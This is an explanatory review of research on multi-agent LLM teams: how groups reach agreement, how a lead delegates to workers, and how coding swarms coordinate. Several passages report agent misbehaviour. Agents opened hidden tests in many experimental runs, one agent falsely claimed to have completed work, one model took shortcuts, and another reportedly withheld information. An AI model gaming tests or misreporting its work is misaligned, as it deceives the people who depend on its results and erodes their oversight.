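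Another explanation, which Pavlova offers in Engelland's article, is that members of a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That doesn't fit the published rules, which pair agents at random. The length of the game may matter more. The maximum number of exchanges grows in proportion to the group's size, so an agent in a group of 128 can receive roughly as many messages as one in a group of eight, but from a much smaller share of the members. Some large groups may have run out of time to agree.

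The accuracy figure is also the average share of agents whose final answer is the right country, not the share of groups that would choose it in a vote. If the right answer is France, a group that splits 60 to 40 in its favour scores 60%, even though it would choose France in a vote.

### Teams and their best member

Agents can also differ in ability, and the practical question for a developer is then whether a team does better than its best member would alone. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of four different models, which held four rounds of discussion and then voted. They report that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the team knows who the expert is. Their own results are more favourable than that:

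| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Best member | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

The reported gaps compare the team with the last column, the score a team would get if it picked a member with the right answer whenever it had one. No single member scored that well. The 41.1% also comes from teams that did not know whom to trust. These teams scored within 2 points of their best single member on four of the five benchmarks and about 10 points below it on MATH-500. Teams told whom to trust beat their best member on four benchmarks, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide whom to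 name for each question, which a real team couldn't do. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

Discussion beat a simple vote on all five benchmarks and doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Debate among copies of one model did less well. A possible reason is that members of a mixed team differ in ability, so a strong member can persuade weak ones who would otherwise outvote it. Pappu and colleagues did not include a control in which agents revised their answers without discussion, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

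Survival exercises that Pappu and colleagues borrowed from psychology provide stronger evidence that teams waste expertise. In these exercises, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster. The researchers gave one agent the expert reasoning behind the official ranking. The teams' error was 79% higher than that agent's in an exercise set on the moon and 56% higher in one set at sea. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help. These teams used the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

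In the transcripts, non-experts often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own. In the moon exercise, more compromise was correlated with a larger gap between the team and its expert (0.55), and more deference to the expert with a smaller one. This kind of compromise is easier in a ranking than in a multiple-choice question, which has no midpoint.

Averaging also explains why larger teams did worse. Suppose the expert correctly places an item 12th and everyone else places it fourth. The average position is eighth in a team of two, sixth in a team of four and fifth in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues found that the gap grew with team size in all three of their psychology exercises. Averaging also limited the damage when they told one member to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted the saboteur's opinion too. They suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages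 compromise, but they did not test this.

### What makes another agent worth adding

Mixing models made answers slightly less redundant. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared 30 copies of Qwen with 30 agents divided equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral. The effective size rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA Diamond. These measured values are more reliable than the upper limits of the fitted curves, which were 1.86, 2.85 and 1.80 for the mixed teams. The curves fit mixed teams poorly, and their predictions from small teams were off by 27% on average.

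Pavlova and Tanaka mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in groups of eight. Alone, the two models identified flags about equally well but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the fragment of the flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that the fragment ruled out. Mixed groups did better than groups made up of either model alone. Tanaka told Engelland that "voting only works if the population is diverse".

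Independent answers are useful even when they don't raise accuracy, because they make agreement more informative. After 30 agents debated GSM-Hard, they were unanimous on 47% of the problems and wrong on more than half of those. Independent self-correcting agents were unanimous on 12% of the problems and wrong on a quarter of those. A developer can therefore treat disagreement between independent agents as a reason to check an answer, but debate tends to remove that disagreement. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent as self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend three to five self-correcting agents for questions that a model usually gets right, and about ten for harder ones.

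Better instructions for using other agents' reports can also help. When all the agents in the flag game could see every current guess, prompts that encouraged them to take those guesses into account raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked only in pairs, strong encouragement backfired because it also helped wrong guesses spread.

New evidence helped most in small groups. When Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one in every eight fragments with a fragment that clearly identified the flag, accuracy rose by 40 points in groups of eight but by only about 17 in groups of 128, although the share of well-informed agents was the same.

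Copies of one model can also find different things if they look in different places, and they don't need to agree on anything to divide a search this way. Anthropic had agents search 15 software projects for security flaws. Separate agents with assigned sections of code found 21 flaws. A team of 45 agents that chose where to look and shared a forum found 266, using about four times as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. Roughly half of the team's finds were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods found about as many flaws per token. The team's larger total therefore came mostly from more computing and a wider search.

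## Delegation between a lead agent and its helpers

Agents that choose their own part of a job sometimes choose the same part. A developer can avoid this by having a lead agent split the task, write a brief for each worker, wait for the results and merge them. Any of these steps can waste work, even when every agent is trying.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which answers research questions by searching the web and a user's files. The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the scaffold cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, each with a separate brief and context window. The workers search independently and return condensed findings. The lead decides whether it has enough information or needs more workers, and a final agent matches the report's claims to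 their sources. All the figures for this system are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

### Writing the brief

In early versions, the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the instruction reasonably, but they couldn't coordinate with one another.

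Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. For the chip shortage, a brief might ask for a dated list of the causes of the 2021 crisis, based on company filings, and tell the worker to leave later years to another worker. The boundary prevents duplication, and a common format makes the results easier to merge. Anthropic changed the briefs along with much else, so its account doesn't show how much the briefs alone contributed.

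Detailed briefs can still leave gaps between the agents' tasks. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) had teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents write a program that calculates invoices in eight steps. Software, not a lead agent, gave each agent full instructions for its own steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, in which each agent had one step, failed in all ten.

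The failures all came from splitting a rounding rule between two agents. The instructions for step seven were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step eight were to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions. In the teams of eight, each went to a different agent, and although every team discussed rounding, none settled how to do it. A lead agent could prevent this by putting the whole rule in both briefs or giving both steps to one worker.

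### Choosing the number of workers

Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Some agents kept searching after they had found enough, or looked endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic therefore wrote rules into the lead's prompt:

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
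| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided responsibilities | No fixed number |

Surplus agents don't necessarily sit idle. In another of Destefanis and Aste's experiments, the instructions for a program came in only four parts, so four members of each eight-agent team had none. Those four sent 62% of the team's messages, averaging 13.7 each compared with 8.4 for agents with a part, because they had to ask the others for everything.

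Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. In one example, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and succeeded, while the single agent failed after a series of slow searches.

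Anthropic also found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from delegation and how much from doing more work. Anthropic says teams succeed "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance.

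*AI & Humans* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, compares Anthropic's account to a manual on delegation. The comparison fits the advice on briefs. The essay also suggests that good delegation matters more than having the best model, but Anthropic's figures don't show this. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

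### Waiting for the workers

Anthropic's lead agent waited for each group of workers to finish before it continued, so it couldn't redirect a worker that had misunderstood its brief, and one slow search could delay the whole system. Starting three to five workers at once, and letting each use several tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Letting the lead agent continue while the workers ran would save more time, but Anthropic expected it to make results harder to combine and errors harder to contain.

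Workers with a messaging tool may still report too late to help the lead agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent had such a tool. Workers sent the lead between 6.8 and 14.2 messages per task but hardly ever wrote to one another. With minimal guidance, workers running on a model called Sol typically reported 82% of the way through their work, shortly before the scaffold would have delivered their results anyway. With different instructions, they typically reported at 61%, and sent interim findings, failed checks and questions while the lead could still respond.

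### Where failed runs go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines traces (full records of runs) from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Several have a lead agent, such as the supervisor in AppWorld that directs agents for services like Gmail and Spotify. Six of the systems had failure rates between 41% and 87% on the benchmarks the researchers chose for them. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, which their developers have since replaced.

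The researchers identified 14 types of failure by studying about 150 traces. To label the 1,642 traces in their final dataset, they used a language model, after comparing its labels with those of human experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Three annotators began at 0.24 and reached 0.88 after rewriting the definitions together. People who had not helped rewrite them might agree less. The language model scored 0.77 against the experts.

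The following types bear most directly on delegation:

| Type of failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Disregarding an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Stopping early | 6.2% |
| Checking the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking the result wrongly | 9.1% |

The first three types, which look most like a refusal to cooperate, together make up only 4.2% of the failures. Stopping early and poor checking make up 23.5%. The most common single type, at 15.7%, is repeating steps an agent had already completed.

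These figures don't prove that withholding is rare in general. An annotator can spot it only by noticing that an agent knew something useful and didn't send it. The agents in these systems also lacked the individual revenue that o3 appeared to protect in Yadav and colleagues' game.

Better role descriptions and a changed structure improved ChatDev's results by up to 15.6%, but the system was still not reliable. Cemri and colleagues suspect that stronger models alone won't solve such problems, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organisation, but they didn't test this.

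Later researchers have changed the list of failures and the way they assign blame. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the original systems had a shared workspace. Three of the 14 types, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three account for about a fifth of the failures Cemri and colleagues recorded. The newer list adds delegation failures, such as "delegation without integration". Its closest match in the original list is ignoring another agent's input.

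Suppose a lead agent writes a vague brief, a helper misreads it, and the lead accepts the wrong result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had experts name the one agent and step most responsible for a failed run, and discuss uncertain cases until they agreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure, because causes can interact. The second approach suits this example better, since either a clear brief or a careful check could have prevented the failure.

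Agreement between annotators was also lower in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), where four experts judged whether agents had grounded their exchanges, for instance by confirming facts instead of assuming them. They reached only 0.40 on a version of kappa for larger groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for its own agents that match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal. It almost certainly repeated the earlier figures, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

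### Messages, shared files and coordinators

A lead can reduce communication by stopping workers from talking to each other, but many teams let all agents talk to one another. Destefanis and Aste recorded 1,902 runs of teams that allowed this. In the task with four parts, each agent had a different piece of one program's instructions. Pairs sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four 28.5 and teams of eight 71.3.

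The number of messages grew at close to the square of the team's size, and most of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. A team of two has two sender-recipient pairs and a team of eight has 56. Between those sizes, messages per pair fell from about three to 1.3. Agents mostly made first contacts before sending repeat messages, although how early they finished making first contacts varied between two batches of identical runs.

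On a longer task with 16 steps, the number of messages levelled off, with teams of eight and 16 both sending about 47, because the larger teams shifted from messaging single agents towards broadcasting to everyone. However, every other agent has to read each broadcast. Jha and colleagues note that one broadcast from each of N agents produces N(N − 1) deliveries, which fill up the agents' contexts.

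Teams of eight sent an average of 34.6 individual messages and 12.3 broadcasts, while teams of 16 sent 12.2 individual messages and 34.0 broadcasts. Because each broadcast goes to every other agent, the smaller teams had about 121 deliveries and the larger teams about 522. If the agents read everything, the larger teams did more than four times as much reading in total, although they sent about the same number of messages.

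Agents can also write information once in a shared file for teammates to read when they need it. On the four-part task, requiring Destefanis and Aste's teams to coordinate through files cut output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. At list prices, output for an eight-agent run would cost about $2.50 instead of $4.30. But on work done as a chain of steps, the requirement raised output by 17% with four agents and 10% with eight, because those agents already passed their work along in files. With 16 agents, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000, and the teams succeeded every time with or without it.

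Naming a coordinator made no clear difference in Destefanis and Aste's experiments. They told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, and expected this to help when two agents had contradictory instructions. Messages didn't concentrate on that agent.

The researchers then found that agents in the first batch had opened the hidden tests in 234 runs, so they repeated the main comparisons with the tests out of reach. Agents still looked for them in four fifths of the new runs. Teams of eight succeeded in 69 of 93 runs with a coordinator and 69 of 91 without one. But the experiment tested the effect of giving one agent the title of coordinator, not the effect of delegation, because the prompts didn't identify the coordinator to the other agents and it couldn't control who received which part or who talked to whom.

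### When a lead helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, workers couldn't communicate, and software simply joined their answers together. In the centralised design, a lead divided the work, checked the results and could order another round. In the decentralised design, agents debated as equals. The hybrid design had a lead but also let workers communicate directly with each other.

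Kim and colleagues tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same overall token budget. The table shows how much two of the designs raised or lowered the single agent's average score, in relative terms:

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent workers | Lead and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
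| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Teams with a lead agent did better than independent workers on five of the six tasks, but clearly better than a single agent on only one. Agents that debated as equals scored 9% above the single agent on web research and 6% above it on office tasks, slightly better than teams with a lead on both. On financial analysis they scored 75% above the single agent, close to the result for teams with a lead.

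The financial questions were easy to divide. Separate workers could read regulatory news, company filings and reports on operations, and the lead could then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks often had only a few steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team with a lead assigned one worker to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see and a third to the crafting. Across the tasks, a team with a lead took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

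On web research, Kim and colleagues found that a team with a lead gained almost nothing over a single agent with the same token budget. This supports Anthropic's view that its teams do better largely because they use more tokens. The comparison with Anthropic's 90.2% gain isn't exact, because the models and questions differed. Kim and colleagues also allowed an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which leaves little room for dividing the work among separate context windows.

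Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold: adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. They derive it from a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × S

where S is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when S is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it.

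In the table, a lead lowered the score on all three tasks where a single agent scored above 45%, which is consistent with the threshold. The threshold also fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and terminal commands. But a single-agent score below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a lead will help, since a lead also lowered the score on terminal commands.

Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remained a significant predictor after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. But that mostly shows that teams do better on tasks a single agent also does well. The term that would show a declining benefit from extra agents did not remain significant.

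They also report that independent workers multiply errors 17.2 times and that a lead limits this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not how often teams fail. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

A lead also didn't eliminate duplicated work. Independent workers scored 0.48 on a measure of how similar their outputs were, and workers under a lead scored 0.41.

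Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same developer in web research teams. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weak workers. Anthropic's system, by contrast, had its stronger model in the lead. Even with a good brief on where to look, a worker still has to find the answer, and a lead that sees only a condensed report may not notice what the worker missed.

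## Coding teams, from pairs to eighty agents

The parts of a program that different agents write have to run together. Programmers usually work on separate branches and later merge them into one shared version, and a change counts only once it is merged. A team of coding agents can therefore write plenty of correct code and still deliver nothing that works.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each task starts from a real open-source project and gives each agent one new feature to add. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers confirmed that they are compatible by writing joint solutions that pass every test. But they deliberately chose features that affect the same code, and in 77% of the tasks even their own separate solutions conflicted.

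Each agent works on its own copy of the project and sees only the description of its own feature. It can message its partner at any time but can't open its partner's files. When both have finished, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, one agent also builds both features alone.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Drop |
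|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The paper's abstract puts the average drop at 30%, but the counts add up to a drop of 46%.

Larger teams did worse still. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall is unavoidable if each added agent brings another feature that has to pass. A 68.6% success rate on two features corresponds to an 83% chance for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four, well above the measured rates.

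Agents working in pairs have to merge their work, which a single agent does not, but this extra step doesn't explain their failures. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Hard coding problems don't explain the failures either, since pairs running on the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

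### Why the pairs failed

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without them. Messages did help before the researchers' software repaired conflicts between the agents' code. That software first tries an ordinary merge. If the result doesn't pass, it keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and as a last resort it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With the ordinary merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude's from 12.3% to 16.7%. The later steps removed the difference, so the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair anyway. Four of the five models had fewer conflicts when they could exchange messages, and a project without automatic repair would probably benefit from them.

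Conflicts were also less common in runs where an agent's first message contained a plan (29.4%, compared with 51.5% of other runs). But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the merged code makes sense.

One task involved a function in Jinja, a Python tool for filling in templates, that groups a list by some attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the function's opening lines. The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 put both options in its own copy, but it reported that agent 1's option was on by default, and neither agent caught the mistake.

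Khatua and colleagues present this as a failure to discuss what to build, as opposed to where to edit. But agent 1 had stated the correct default in one of its messages, so agent 2 had the information and didn't use it.

That was also the most common cause when the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. For example, one announced that it had added two settings, but the merged code contained only one. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, as when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. With only 50 runs, each share could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the three causes is uncertain.

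The agent had no private payoff to protect when it falsely claimed to have finished its work, although the claim looks like shirking. Khatua and colleagues suspect the cause is a habit from training. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be lying, but an agent on a separate branch can't check what its partner says. The researchers did not test this explanation.

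*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (Stanford HAI, 2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that a conflict would follow if its partner added a certain piece of code, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's piece. The article says a human colleague would take this as an insult, but it may have been a reasonable plan carried out badly. Git, the software that tracks and merges the versions, accepts a change without a conflict if both sides make it identically, and agent 2 in the Jinja task copied its partner's part for that reason. In both cases the plan failed because the copy was inexact.

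### Letting partners see each other's code

By May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), had results for pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could fetch each other's code through Git. It also had results for pairs with a lead agent. In these pairs, each agent built a feature, both shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes, and the lead then combined the features.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
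|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents with shared code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member, with formal requests and replies | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without them | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

For pairs of coding agents, access to the partner's code seems to matter more than a newer model. In runs on 50 of its tasks, CooperBench (2026) found that GPT-5.5 pairs solved 27% without shared code, about the same as GPT-5 pairs in January, and 56% with it. A single agent solved 51%. The gap between pairs and single agents had therefore shrunk from 20 points to about five, a difference that could be chance. The result depends on the scaffold. With a different one, pairs that shared code solved 42%, while a single agent solved 56%.

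The advantage of having a lead agent is modest. The 61% excludes 16 tasks without a usable result, and counting those as failures lowers it to 60%. The version without formal requests had only one such task, so its advantage over a single agent is more certain. In the lead agent's scaffold, the scratchpad and the task list appeared to matter most. On the 50-task set, removing the scratchpad cut the number of solved tasks from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut it to 20.

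With the formal requests, the lead spent turns reminding the other member to mark items on the task list as done. Removing the requests did not reduce accuracy. The design also divided the work unevenly. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then worked for about as long again, merging the two features and rerunning tests. The lead therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the pair's working time, even though neither agent was slacking.

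In 32% of the equal pairs, both agents handed in identical code. Most of these pairs can't have lost a feature, although the website's first analysis treats identical code as a failure in which the agents copy each other until one feature disappears. Only 13% of the pairs had different versions that merged cleanly, but 51% passed, so many pairs with identical or conflicting code must have passed too. Two agents that fetch each other's work and end up with the same complete program have succeeded, and the later analysis lists identical versions as likely to pass.

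*TeamBench* (2026), which forces agents to keep to separate roles, found that teams help when a single agent struggles but hurt when it already performs well. In its 40 sessions with people, those who worked with an agent often lapsed into quick approval, which is closer to social loafing than anything the pairs of agents did.

### Hundreds of agents and a shared list

Pairs of agents can wait for a lead to merge their work, but waiting becomes harder as a team grows. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one project for weeks.

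Its first design gave all agents equal status and a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, and some edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

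A lock of this kind limits output regardless of how many agents there are. If a task takes ten minutes and an agent holds the lock for four of them, the team can finish at most one task every four minutes. Two and a half agents could match that rate if they never had to wait, so adding a twentieth agent only makes the queue longer.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely, and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for getting a feature to work from start to finish, and the agents worked for long periods without making progress.

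This is one of the clearest reports of a coding team losing momentum. Lin blames the lack of a hierarchy, but there are other possible explanations. A big change takes longer to write, so a teammate is more likely to alter the same code in the meantime, and small changes are most likely to survive. The models may also prefer easy tasks even when they work alone. Lin doesn't compare the team with a single agent choosing from the same list, so it's unclear whether working in a team made the agents cautious.

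Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers took a task, ignored everything else until it was finished, and then added their changes to the shared branch. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. The next cycle started fresh to stop agents from drifting or fixating on one approach. Lin says this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers could add to the same branch with few conflicts.

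Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed. Merging by the lead did help in pairs, and the difference is probably due to scale. A lead that spends two minutes combining two features delays one partner, while an integrator for hundreds of workers makes many of them wait, as a lock does.

The agents' most ambitious project was a web browser. They wrote over a million lines of code for it in about a week, but line counts measure only activity. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected imperfections. Another team spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. Its version passed automated checks but still needed careful human review.

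The choice of model also affected persistence. Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept its focus over long periods, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early, take shortcuts and hand control back. This looks like a habit from training, since the models were doing the same kind of work. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the scaffold. Cursor changed all three and published no measurements that separate their effects, so we can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the planners and the judge.

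### Sixteen agents and one kernel

A team can manage without planners if something else divides the work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents that had no lead and could not message one another. Their task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run.

An ordinary coding agent solves part of a long problem and then waits for a person to reply. Carlini's scaffold avoided this wait by starting a new session whenever one ended. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. These lock files didn't cause the waiting that Cursor saw, probably because each one covered a single task rather than the whole list.

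At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so the agents could divide the work by each picking a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. They got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the kernel is one enormous program, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

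Carlini got the agents moving again with GCC, an established compiler he could trust to be correct. For each trial, new test software compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. The rest were fine if the kernel worked, but if it failed, one of them had exposed a bug, and the software could narrow down which one by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Agents testing different selections of files found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required another method.

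The task stayed the same, but a test now gave each agent a different result. The agents had been working hard on the kernel all along, so neither a stronger incentive nor a reminder would have helped.

Carlini also found that Claude can't tell how much time is passing and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could see whether its latest change had broken anything. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered the whole set.

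After two weeks and nearly $20,000 in computing charges, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three families of processor, although for one of them it used GCC to compile the code for an early stage of start-up. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for his own work on compilers, was generally impressed by the code. But programs built with the compiler run less efficiently than those built with GCC with all optimisation turned off, and by the end of the project new features and fixes frequently broke old ones. The project shows that a team of agents can do the job, but Carlini didn't test whether a single agent could do it with the same budget.

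### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

In the experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, the agents had much less guidance. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an open-world, text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

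Anthropic tracked two measures. The merged share is the fraction of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the run. Code sharing describes how far an agent works on files that others also write. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file written by other agents. To average over files, Anthropic gives more weight to those in which the agent wrote a larger proportion. If s_f is the proportion of file f that the agent wrote, then

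code sharing = Σ s_f × (1 − s_f) / Σ s_f

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09)/1, or 0.18. An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote 10% of each of many files scores 0.9. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, about 11 and 12 per agent, and both left most of them open. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the median agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged most of its requests while also sharing a fair amount of code.

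For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests that were merged fell steeply as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80. A simple calculation shows why. If every agent has one request open and any two requests have a 2% chance of conflicting, a request has an 83% chance of avoiding conflict with the nine others in a swarm of 10, but only a 20% chance with the 79 others in a swarm of 80. Every merge also changes the code that the remaining requests build on, so an agent may have to redo its work several times before it is merged. Agents that keep to their own files avoid both the conflicts and the rework.

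The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents each opened about one request an hour, but most of these requests were not merged, so they added nothing to the game.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed which teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. A third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. None of this made much difference. Cursor did have success with planners, but it built a pipeline in which planners created tasks and workers only carried them out, whereas Anthropic only described the hierarchy in a prompt. Destefanis and Aste likewise found that giving one agent the title of coordinator didn't help.

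All the games were poor. They ran at speeds unsuited to humans, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. The compiler team could use tests to check whether each change was an improvement, but the game swarms had no comparable way to check whether a game was fun. A high merged share therefore means that agents got their changes accepted, but the changes may still have been bad.

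### Why dependence between parts matters

The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws kept finding them at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of the stalling that Cursor's equal-status agents showed. The team reviewed its own findings, and a separate agent judged whether each was new and valid. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. On the same code, both approaches found a similar number of flaws per token.

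When a team of agents searches for flaws and one agent misses a flaw, the others' findings still count, but one bad part of a program can stop all the other parts from working. If 80 agents each do their part correctly 99% of the time, independently of one another, a search collects about 79 of the 80 parts on average, while a program that needs every part works only 45% of the time. At 95% reliability, the search still collects 76 parts on average, but the program works less than 2% of the time.

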